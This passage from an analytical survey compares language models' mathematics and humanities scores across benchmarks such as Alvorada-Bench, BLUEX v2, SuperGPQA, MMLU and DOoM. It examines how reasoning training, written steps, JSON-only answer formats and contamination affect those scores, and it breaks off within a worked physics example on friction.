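A reference answer alone brought most of the improvement, so the method still depends on someone knowing what a good response looks like. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, judged the responses in both training and testing, which may have inflated the HealthBench gains. The GPQA result avoids this weakness because its questions are multiple choice. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, so their results don't show whether checklists work for literature or history.

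*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods, describes a study in which combining automatic checks for exact problems with checklists for open questions worked better than using either alone. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use subject experts to guide the checklists. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a method that uses mixed rewards to train models in creative writing.

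The humanities still trail the sciences in resources for training reasoning models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveys specialised reasoning models, training methods, datasets and tests in 28 academic disciplines and scores each from 0 to 3. For training resources, the social sciences and humanities averaged 1.94, the life sciences 2.17, and the physical sciences and engineering 2.36. The survey found no dedicated reasoning model for history and archaeology, for the study of arts and cultures, or for sociology and education. The scores probably understate the lead of mathematics, because any field with more than six relevant papers gets the top mark.

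### Does the gain come from the training, the longer working or the base model?

DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 share a base model, so differences between them must come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

| Test | V3 (conventional) | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
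| SimpleQA (obscure facts, English) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, Chinese) | 68.0% | 66.4% | 63.7% |

The training doubled R1's score in contest mathematics. On obscure facts, R1 gained five points in English and lost four in Chinese, as one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it already knows. Contamination is unlikely to explain the mathematics result, since R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to be in its training data.

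Longer working contributes to this gain, but extra tokens alone are not enough. DeepSeek had GPT-4o attempt each 2024 AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On the 366 competition problems, 16 attempts by GPT-4o used more tokens in total than one by R1 but brought little improvement. Separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can correct itself within one long chain. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o and R1 have different base models. Akter and colleagues' models share a base, and the one trained on the mixture scored slightly higher on average than the one trained on mathematics alone, while using 28% fewer tokens in its correct responses.

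The effects of training and of longer reasoning are hard to separate, because the training makes longer reasoning useful. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning.

The base model matters as well. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores hardly improved, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. It also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, so size is not the whole explanation. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary chat version scored 7.9%.

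This small experiment also answers the concern that R1-Zero might have picked up some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain V3-Base contained many answers written by those models. The Qwen2-Math base model predates o1, so it could not have copied the output of a reasoning model of that kind.

A small model can learn much of the skill by imitation. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. It trained another copy without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, and that copy scored 72.6%. Both started from the same model, so the difference came from the quality of the working the second copy learned from. Reinforcement learning on a large model can thus produce ways of working through problems that smaller models would have difficulty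 learning on their own.

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) looked for traces of the training inside the networks by measuring how much the vectors in each layer change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers most involved in processing each token. In five reasoning models, these changes were generally larger in reasoning that led to a correct answer than in reasoning that led to a wrong one. The difference was large in mathematics and much smaller in history and law. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics but is not a reasoning model, showed no consistent difference, which suggests that practice in mathematics is not enough to produce the pattern. But the models also differ in size, developer and pretraining, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning is the cause.

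## Did reasoning models close the gap on Brazilian entrance exams?

On multiple-choice questions, the best reasoning models of 2025 narrowed the gap between calculation and the humanities to about a point. On written exams for two of the same universities, the best models of early 2026 still scored a few points lower in mathematics than in history. It is less clear how much of the progress came from reasoning training, because the larger of the two studies did not let conventional models write out their steps.

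### Twenty models on five exams

Godoy tested twenty models in August 2025 on Alvorada-Bench, a set of 4,515 multiple-choice questions from 126 sittings of five exams. A program extracted the questions from the official PDFs and matched them with the official answers. A language model then filtered out questions that depended on a picture, such as a graph or a map. Each model answered every question under three different prompts, for a total of 270,900 answers.

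| Exam | Purpose | Questions | Years | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | National school-leaving exam | 1,629 | 2010–2024 | 86.2% |
| UNICAMP | Admission to the University of Campinas | 716 | 2011–2025 | 86.1% |
| FUVEST | Admission to the University of São Paulo | 1,303 | 1981–2025 | 82.1% |
| ITA | Aeronautical engineering | 720 | 2008–2024 | 68.1% |
| IME | Military engineering | 147 | 2017–2023 | 61.4% |

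The average falls by 24.8 points from ENEM to IME, which Godoy attributes to the heavy computation in the engineering exams. Those exams are harder, but they also concentrate on mathematics, physics and chemistry, so their averages would be lower even if the questions in each subject were no harder than ENEM's.

Godoy also compared scores across Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require. Accuracy averaged 92.4% on "remember" questions, 92.0% on "understand" questions and only 69.7% on "apply" questions. It was 87.8% on "evaluate" questions, which the taxonomy ranks as more demanding than "apply". The "apply" scores ranged from 39.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 97.6% for o3 Pro. Each model classified the questions itself as part of its reply, so two models may have put different questions under "apply". The pattern probably reflects the difference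 between recall and calculation, because questions that call for a formula fit "apply" best.

The seven highest overall scores all belong to reasoning models, from o3 Pro at 94.6% down to o3-mini at 88.2%. The eighth reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 82.0%, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (86.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (83.5%). The eight reasoning models averaged 91.0% and the other twelve 74.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Claude 4 models can also reason at length if the user turns that mode on, but Godoy does not mention doing so, so this section counts them as conventional.

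In mathematics, o3 scored 93.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner 93.7%, while the average for all twenty models was 62.7%. Godoy does not give o3's humanities score in the text, but it can be estimated from the other figures. Since o3 got 94.55% of all the questions right, with 93.8% in mathematics and 94.5% in the natural sciences, it must have got about 94.9% of the 2,089 questions in the human sciences and languages, about one point above its mathematics score.

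Godoy says that mathematics scores improved by more than 48 points over "baseline models" but does not name them. A baseline 48 points below o3 would have scored about 46%, which fits the average conventional model. If the eight reasoning models averaged between 85% and 94% in mathematics, the twelve conventional models must have averaged between 42% and 48% to give the overall mean of 62.7%. In the human sciences, the overall mean was 93.9%, so the conventional models must have averaged at least 89.8% even if every reasoning model scored 100%. Their gap between the two subjects would therefore have been more than 40 points.

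Godoy also compares the models with Brazilian students on the 2024 ENEM. All twenty beat the students in the humanities, languages and natural sciences, but GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest overall, scored below them in mathematics. The student scores come from a paper dated August 2024, before that year's exam in November, so they must be from earlier exams.

### Prompts that allowed only JSON

All three prompts in Godoy's appendix open with a rule that the reply must be valid JSON and nothing else, and repeat the rule at the end. This shared rule matters more than the differences between the prompts. JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, puts a label before each value. The reply has four values in a fixed order: the letter of the chosen option, a difficulty rating, a confidence rating and the Bloom category.

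The first prompt adds nothing to these instructions. The second asks the model to answer as a high-achieving Brazilian student and suggests exam techniques such as ruling out options. The third, which Godoy calls the chain-of-thought prompt, asks the model to reason step by step by identifying what the question asks, breaking down the information, examining each option and justifying why the wrong ones are eliminated. But the reply has no field for this working, and the answer letter comes first. A conventional model that follows the rule has to choose the letter after writing only an opening bracket and a label. For the calcium sulfite question, it has to do all nine operations before writing "B", with nowhere to write down the 292.5 grams or the 2.4375 moles.

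A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before its reply begins, so a rule about the format of the answer need not affect the working. According to DeepSeek's documentation for DeepSeek Reasoner, the service returns the chain of thought in one field and the final answer in another, and by default the two together can run to 32,000 tokens. The model can therefore use thousands of tokens on the calcium sulfite question and then return four values in the required format.

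This explains why the choice of prompt made almost no difference. For most models, accuracy varied by less than one point between the three prompts. The largest spread was 1.6 points, for Claude 3 Opus, while o3 varied by 0.1 points. Godoy concludes that careful prompting is largely redundant for reasoning models. This is reasonable, since they work through the problem whatever the prompt. For conventional models, the comparison shows only that the wording of a request for a direct answer matters little, because all three prompts called for direct answers.

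Some conventional models may have written steps despite the rule. Ariel and colleagues found that many models do this when a prompt asks for the answer alone. Godoy does not report checking for it. But if it had happened often, the prompt that asked for steps would probably have produced more of them than the other two, and the mathematics results should have differed between prompts.

Godoy did not repeat the experiment that Nunes and colleagues had run on the 2022 ENEM, where solved examples with written steps raised GPT-4's mathematics score by about 23 points. The two weaker models made similar gains, with GPT-3.5-turbo rising from 36.4% to 54.5% and code-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, from 27.3% to 50.0%. But written steps lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's scores from 84.6% to 65.4% in the natural sciences and from 81.8% to 69.7% in languages. A prompt that actually allowed steps would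 probably have raised some scores on Alvorada-Bench and lowered others.

### What a reply format can cost

In an earlier study, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of several words and give their reasoning and answer in separate JSON fields. With OpenAI's JSON mode on, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help.

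The effect of requiring JSON depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, JSON mode did about as well as ordinary text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers leaves fewer ways to make a mistake on these tasks. If the same holds for exams, a JSON-only rule would lower scores much more in mathematics than in history, widening the measured gap between the subjects.

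More recent evidence comes from Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, who gave GPT-4o mini 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection of high-school competition problems. The model had to reply in one of four ways:

| Form of the reply | Correct | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Valid JSON with no prescribed fields | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with many required fields, including the steps | 34% | 852 |
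| Only the fields of a function call | 10% | 328 |

A function call is a message with fixed fields that a model sends to another program. In the last row, the model had to answer with a function call and in practice wrote nothing beforehand, so any reasoning had to fit inside the fields. Accuracy fell by 50 points in this condition, which is the closest to Godoy's. The drop in the second row could be due to chance. In the third row, the model could still write its steps, but only while filling in a complicated form. Accuracy was 59.6% with free text and 37.4% with the form, but it recovered to 56.7% when the model reasoned freely first and then converted the result to JSON.

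Godoy also tested GPT-4o mini, which came nineteenth of twenty models with 65.0%. Fan's figures can't be used directly to correct that score, because the MATH problems are harder than most ENEM questions and have no answer options to guess from.

Formatting requirements hurt stronger models less. Fan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% on the same problems with the detailed JSON and 89.3% without it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that six models with public parameters all lost accuracy on average when they had to reply in a structured format, and that the losses were more consistent in mathematics than in graduate-level science. Letting the models think first, or reformat in a second pass, recovered most of the loss. Most of the recent commercial models in the same tests lost almost no accuracy.

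These experiments don't show that a newer conventional model would have done well under Godoy's prompts. Their structured replies left room for reasoning, and the strong models reasoned and formatted at the same time. If the answer letter comes first, even a strong model can't reason in its reply before answering.

### DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner

Comparing o3 with GPT-4.1 Nano doesn't separate the effects of size, pretraining and reasoning. DeepSeek's two models are the closest matched pair on Alvorada-Bench. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 92.7% overall and DeepSeek Chat 79.1%, so the reasoning model made about 65% fewer errors.

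Godoy dates the tests only to August, so it is unclear which versions were tested, because DeepSeek replaced both models on 21 August 2025, according to its *Change Log* (2026). Before then, "deepseek-chat" was the March 2025 update of V3, the conventional model from the previous section, and "deepseek-reasoner" was the May 2025 update of R1. From that day, both names pointed to V3.1, with its thinking mode off for Chat and on for Reasoner. Either way, the two are closely related, since V3 and R1 were developed from the same base model.

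The difference between the two is about 614 questions. If all of these had been in mathematics, DeepSeek Chat would have scored about 13% there, below the 20% expected from guessing. The gain must therefore have extended to other subjects, most likely physics and chemistry.

But comparing DeepSeek Reasoner with DeepSeek Chat doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because Reasoner was also the only one of the two that could write out its working. DeepSeek reports that the March 2025 update raised V3's score on AIME, the American contest for strong high-school students, from 39.6% to 59.4%. A conventional model that can solve more than half of those problems should be able to handle many ENEM questions if it can write out its working. Some of the 13.6-point gap must come from not letting Chat do so.

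### Could the models have seen the questions?

The exams are public and may be in the models' training data, so the scores on Alvorada-Bench are upper bounds on how well the models would do on unseen exams. Godoy gives no breakdown by year that would show whether models did worse on exams too recent to be in their training data.

An earlier comparison of this kind was inconclusive. On ENEM questions that needed no pictures, mathematics or chemical notation, Nunes and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 94.6% on the exams of 2009 to 2017 and 90.9% on the 2022 exam, which was newer than its training data. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 had partly memorised the older answers. But the 2022 exam had only 88 such questions, so the 3.7-point difference is barely more than one standard error. The GPT-3.5 models scored about the same or higher on the 2022 exam.

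The JSON-only rule, despite its faults, provides some evidence that conventional models had not memorised the mathematics answer keys wholesale. A model can give a memorised answer without any working, so memorising the keys would have put their scores well above the 42% to 48% they apparently averaged. This evidence is weaker for reasoning models, which may have practised on old exam problems during reinforcement learning. Memorised answers could also explain part of the models' history scores, which were over 90% even without room to write out their reasoning.

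### Written answers, marked point by point

The second test avoids the JSON problem because the models had to write out their answers. For BLUEX v2 (June 2026), Santos and colleagues took questions from the second-phase exams of UNICAMP and USP for 2022 to 2025 and split them into 919 subquestions. They left out 39 whose official answers include a drawing, and 21 models answered the other 880. When a question had several parts, each model had its own answers to the earlier parts available, as a student would, so an early mistake could carry over.

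Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model made by Maritaca AI, marked the answers. It turned each official answer into a list of points, then judged which points each response contained. One question asks for the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, in muscle contraction. The list has three points: ATP provides the energy, it detaches the links between two proteins, and the proteins are actin and myosin. A response that leaves out the detaching gets two points of three, or 6.67 out of 10. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

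| Model | Mathematics | Philosophy | Gap | History | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6 | 61.0 | 30.4 | 55.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 83.3 | 23.2 | 77.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 88.8 | 6.7 | 85.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.5 | 89.6 | 4.1 | 86.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 6.4 | 91.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 93.2 | 6.5 | 92.2 | 5.5 |

Philosophy was the highest-scoring subject on average and mathematics the lowest. But philosophy has only 63 subquestions, compared with 241 in mathematics and 270 in history, so history is a more reliable comparison for mathematics.

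Models differed far more in mathematics than in the humanities. The first three models in the table are small, with seven or eight billion parameters. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, two generations of Alibaba's models, the mathematics score rose by 22.0 points and the history score by 8.1. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Their pretraining also differs, so reasoning may not account for all of the 22-point gain in mathematics.

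Santos and colleagues do not state whether they switched on thinking mode for the models that have one, but the costs they list offer a hint. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers cost $21.41, more than four times as much as GPT-5.4's ($4.61). Qwen3.5-27B's cost $5.25, also more than GPT-5.4's, although a model of its size is normally much cheaper per token. Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B therefore probably wrote long chains of thought, while GPT-5.4 may have written little beyond its answers. This evidence is weak because the listed costs add up to about $49, but the stated total is $43.

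Three features of the test limit how far one can trust small differences. The first is that 55.7% of the questions include images, which the models received only as written descriptions. Scores on these questions therefore reflect reasoning about a description. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the models tested, wrote the descriptions with access to the question. A description may leave out a detail of a geometric figure or point out a feature that a student would have to notice.

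Sabiá-4 wrote the marking lists and judged the answers, and it was also one of the 21 models tested, scoring 8.60 out of 10. Some of the researchers work for its maker. Santos and colleagues argue that the marking lists follow official answers and say they saw no sign of favouritism.

The human check on the judge, Sabiá-4, was small. Two reviewers marked five models' answers to 11 subquestions, deciding whether to award each of 200 points. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the points, and Sabiá-4 agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Most of its errors were points it should have withheld. Because the 11 subquestions covered nine subjects, the check can't show whether Sabiá-4 is equally lenient in mathematics and history.

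The exams are public, so models released in 2026 may have trained on all four years. Santos and colleagues found that scores were not markedly higher on the 2022 and 2023 exams than on the 2024 and 2025 exams, but this is evidence against memorization only if the later exams were new to the models.

### What steps and training each contributed

Neither test compares the same models with and without written steps, so dividing the gap requires combining results from different exams. In the next table, "humanities" means the human sciences for GPT-4, the human sciences and languages together for o3, and history for the other models.

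| Model and form of answer | Test | Mathematics | Humanities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | ENEM 2022 | 50.0 | 94.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4, written steps | ENEM 2022 | 72.7 | 94.6 | 21.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout, written answer | BLUEX v2 | 73.9 | 83.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, written answer | BLUEX v2 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 6.5 |
| o3, hidden reasoning, then a letter | Alvorada-Bench | 93.8 | 94.9 | 1.1 |
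| Gemini 3.1 Pro, written answer | BLUEX v2 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 5.5 |

Writing out its steps removed about half of GPT-4's gap in 2023. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B, newer models that answer without a separate thinking stage, had gaps of between six and ten points when they could write freely. The gap for conventional models under the JSON-only rule was more than 40 points. Partial credit makes the two tests hard to compare exactly, but marking alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

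On exams at this level, being allowed to write out steps probably accounts for about half of the 48-point improvement in mathematics, and perhaps more for the newer conventional models. Rerunning Godoy's twelve conventional models with a field for working before the answer letter would give a much better estimate.

Reasoning training accounts for much of the rest, and it matters more when models are small or problems are hard. The jump from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B suggests that it matters more for small models, since both could write out their answers. DeepSeek's own comparison supports the point about hard problems, since R1 solved about twice as many of the 2024 AIME problems as V3 when both could work in steps. On the written Brazilian exams, the training made less difference to strong models, and Qwen3-30B Instruct came within about six points of Gemini 3.1 Pro in mathematics.

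A small gap remains on the written exams. All 21 models scored lower in mathematics than in history, and among the five best overall the difference ranged from 4.3 to 8.5 points. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model had the same image descriptions and the same judge, so a bias in either would affect all of them alike. The judge, Sabiá-4, disagreed with the human reviewers on more than one point in ten, and slightly harsher marking in mathematics could produce a gap of this size.

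## Does the gap close on other and harder tests, or does it reverse?

On the Brazilian exams, reasoning models brought mathematics scores to within a few points of humanities scores. Those exams are now fairly easy for the best models, so their scores can't differ much between subjects. On several harder tests, models now score higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. This reversal comes partly from better calculation and partly from small models that know little history. Physics has improved much less than mathematics.

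### Graduate-level questions with ten options

*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contains 26,529 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in 13 disciplines. The questions have 9.67 options on average, so guessing would score about 10%. Du, Yao and colleagues count 66.3% of the science questions as needing calculation or formal reasoning, compared with only 1.0% of the history questions. Conventional models could write up to 4,000 tokens per question and reasoning models up to 32,000, so both had room to work through a problem.

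| Model | Kind | Science | History | History minus science (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Conventional | 40.7% | 52.5% | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Conventional | 39.8% | 50.0% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 48.3% | 47.2% | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Conventional | 39.3% | 30.7% | −8.6 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 61.8% | 61.0% | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 63.7% | 55.2% | −8.5 |
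| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | Reasoning | 61.7% | 36.8% | −24.9 |

GPT-4o had the usual gap, scoring lower in science than in history. o1 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o in science and 8 points higher in history, which made the two subjects level. R1 scored higher in science than in history. o3-mini had by far the largest reversal because it scored 24 points lower than o1 in history, while doing no better in science.

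A reversal can also occur without reasoning training. Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model from Alibaba, nearly matched GPT-4o in science but trailed it by 22 points in history.

The test is better for comparing models than for comparing subjects. Du and colleagues trimmed the easy questions based on how often existing models answered them correctly, so the remaining questions do not fairly represent each subject. They also rated 43% of the science questions as hard, but only 3 of the 674 history questions. Science and engineering account for 95% of the hard questions.

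### Which subjects gained from reasoning?

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1, built on the same base, gives a better idea of what the later training added.

| Discipline | Questions | Need calculation or formal reasoning | V3 | R1's gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 347 | 0.3% | 43.2% | 19.9 | 35% |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 55.4% | 47.2% | 15.9 | 30% |
| Science | 9,838 | 66.3% | 48.3% | 15.4 | 30% |
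| Law | 656 | 0.5% | 51.1% | 14.2 | 29% |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3.3% | 46.1% | 13.8 | 26% |
| History | 674 | 1.0% | 47.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Literature and arts | 1,676 | 0.6% | 45.2% | 7.2 | 13% |

Philosophy gained the most, about 20 points, though it and law should have gained little if reasoning helped only with calculation. Philosophy's lead over science may be chance, because a gain measured on 347 questions has a standard error of nearly four points, but the gain itself is too large to dismiss.

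Formal logic may explain some of the gain in philosophy. The philosophy questions include logic, and Du and colleagues aimed for at least 50 questions in each subfield. But they label only one philosophy question as needing calculation or formal reasoning, so the label must miss at least some of the logic. Law has no logic subfield, so its gain needs another explanation. A question with ten similar options gives a model plenty to compare and rule out, which may be why the gains here are larger than those *To CoT or not to CoT?* found outside mathematics.

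History and literature gained about half as much as science. The average history question is only 28 tokens long, with options of about five tokens, which leaves little to work through if the model doesn't know the fact. Question length can't fully explain the smaller gain, though, because the agriculture questions are just as short and gained 13 points. R1's later training also seems to have lowered its history score. R1-Zero, its predecessor, scored 58.6%, 3.4 points above R1.

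### Leaked questions or missing facts?

Du and colleagues point out that o1-mini and o3-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, scored below o1 except in science and engineering. They see this as a possible sign of data leakage, their term for contamination. They also found that GPT-4o, o1-mini and Google's Gemini Flash often gave the same wrong answers as exercise websites, with the same faulty working, which is some evidence that the models had memorised those sites.

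This evidence doesn't explain the pattern well. GPT-4o had apparently memorised the same sites, but it did better in history than in science. The researchers also corrected the faulty answers they found, so a model that had memorised the original answer would lose marks. And o1-mini did fall behind o1 in the technical subjects, by 10.7 points in science and 13.8 in engineering, while only o3-mini kept up.

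Limited knowledge explains more. A small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and reasoning can't supply the missing ones. Two comparisons in the *SuperGPQA* results support this:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in several sizes. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added 9.6 points in science and 16.9 in history.
- o3-mini has three settings for how long it reasons. Going from low to high added 8.5 points in science and 3.9 in history.

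Size therefore helped history more, and longer reasoning helped science more. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the size of o3-mini. Du and colleagues suggest that specialised reasoning models may give up some breadth of knowledge. In their tests, o3-mini scored 56.2% on hard questions and 53.1% on easy ones, while GPT-4o scored 23.5% on hard questions and 56.8% on easy ones.

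Du and colleagues also compared the ten best models in each discipline. Scores varied most in history, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, compared with 5.8 in engineering. They attribute this to the cultural nuance and context that the humanities require. But with questions this short, the variation seems more likely to come from differences in how many facts each model stores.

### MMLU with the thinking mode switched off

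GPT-3 did slightly better in MMLU's humanities subjects than in STEM. Newer models do better in STEM, even with their reasoning mode switched off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on MMLU this way and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each reply contained at least one step of reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Humanities | STEM | Humanities replies with reasoning | STEM replies with reasoning |
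|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 83.0% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.6% | 91.3% | 4.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 90.6% | 49.8% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% | 94.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |

STEM leads by 11 to 21 points. However, the models still wrote steps in their ordinary replies to 60% to 86% of the STEM questions, so these are not direct answers. Qwen3-32B wrote steps for most STEM questions and almost none of the humanities ones.

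MMLU's humanities average also includes law and moral scenarios, so a low score there doesn't mean a model is poor at history or philosophy. The questions have been public since 2020, and training on them may have raised scores in every subject group.

Lei and colleagues also tried to stop the models from reasoning step by step. Telling them to answer directly cut the share of multiple-choice replies with visible reasoning from 45.6% to 5.4%. In a stronger method, the researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to an empty answer box, and let the model continue from there. The table gives the average accuracy of the same four models.

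| Type of question | Thinking mode off | Reply starts with an answer box |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (BoolQ, StrategyQA) | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open answer, all mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 83.8% | 32.8% |

Mathematics scores fell by 51 points. Some of that drop may come from the unusual format, because models sometimes left the box empty or put their working inside it, and only the first box counted. But recent models still depend heavily on written steps for mathematics.

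Multiple-choice scores in science can also overstate how well a model calculates. Lei and colleagues took the MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions with numerical answers and removed the options, so that Qwen3-32B had to produce the number itself. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.6%, although it wrote out steps in 90% of its replies. Lucky guesses can't account for the whole difference, because a model that could solve 52.6% of the questions and guessed at the rest would score about 64% with four options and 57% with ten. The options probably also helped the model check a result or work backwards from the choices.

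### Mathematics that the models had not seen

The writers of Korea's college entrance exam, the CSAT, spend about 40 days in isolation before exam day, so models can be tested on questions that weren't in their training data. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) typed out all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release in November 2025 and immediately began testing 24 models.

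Thirteen of the questions have no answer options and ask for a whole number between 0 and 999, so guessing earns almost no points on them. Several GPT-5 models scored 100 out of 100 with some combinations of prompt language and input format. Grok 4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97. The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 and cost about one cent to run. These results show that models don't need memorised answers for a near-perfect score in school mathematics. The study left out the exam's other papers, so its results can't be used to compare mathematics with other subjects.

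Mistakes clustered in calculus and in the questions worth the most marks. In the GPT-5 series, increasing the reasoning effort raised the score from 82.6 to 100 but used four to five times as many tokens.

But reasoning doesn't help equally at every level of difficulty. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared small models, including two built from Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model: its ordinary chat version and a version that had learned long reasoning from R1's output. Each model had three attempts at a problem. On GSM-Plus, a set of primary-school problems, the chat version solved 84.3% and the reasoning version 79.4%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the American contest, the chat version solved 22.7% and the reasoning version 46.0%. On the easy test alone, reasoning would have looked slightly harmful, which is one reason why results from easy and hard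 exams disagree.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems require full written proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote that he had found it "working with Claude" (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's mathematical library, certified that the statement and the proof are correct (Lean community blog, *Lean verification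 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Earlier in the year, according to Anthropic, Claude had found a related new result after failing to settle the hypothesis.

Research results like this can't measure the gap between subjects, because nobody has a comparable scale for new work in history. The proof also involved a mathematician and a proof checker, so it doesn't show how a model would do alone in an exam. But it shows that models can contribute to chains of exact steps far longer than any exam requires.

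### Physics has not kept up with mathematics

An average score for "science" can hide large differences between subjects. *DOoM* (Kuleshov, Kompanets and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on Russian-language problems in mathematics and physics, from school exercises to olympiads, and all 26 scored higher in mathematics than in physics.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
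| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 24.5% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 43.2% | 25.5% | 17.7 |
| o3 | 86.8% | 46.9% | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 58.2% | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.0% | 50.0% | 41.0 |

GPT-5 made 84% fewer errors than GPT-4o in mathematics but only 34% fewer in physics. The change between models is more informative than the scores because nobody matched the two sets of problems for difficulty.

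The marking method may also have lowered the physics scores. A program compares each answer with the reference as a fraction, then as a whole number, then as an expression. Kuleshov and colleagues mention no allowance for rounding or units, which matter more in physics than in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0% in physics and 37.9% in mathematics, which looks more like a problem with its answer format than complete ignorance of physics.

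They suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that the web contains a great deal of formal mathematics in the form of code, proofs and equations, but less material that teaches physical reasoning. The other is that the questions used to train R1 had a similar imbalance. Chemistry and biology made up most of the science set, leaving perhaps a fifth for physics and everything else.

The other reason is that a physics problem requires the solver to build a model of the situation before choosing any equations. Suppose a 2 kg block rests on a table and someone pulls it with a force of 10 newtons at 30 degrees above the horizontal. The coefficient of friction (the ratio of the friction to the force pressing the surfaces together) is 0.5 until the block slips and 0.4 once it slides. How fast does the block accelerate?

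1. The pull has a sideways part of 8.66 newtons and an upward part of 5 newtons.
2. The block weighs 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 newtons. The upward part of the pull carries 5 of these, so the block presses on the table with 14.6 newtons.
3. Before the block slips, friction can reach at most 0.5 × 14.6 = 7.3 newtons. The sideways pull is stronger, so the block slides.
4. While it slides, friction is 0.4 × 14.6 = 5.84 newtons.
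5. The acceleration is (8.66 − 5.84) ÷ 2 = 1.41 metres per second squared.

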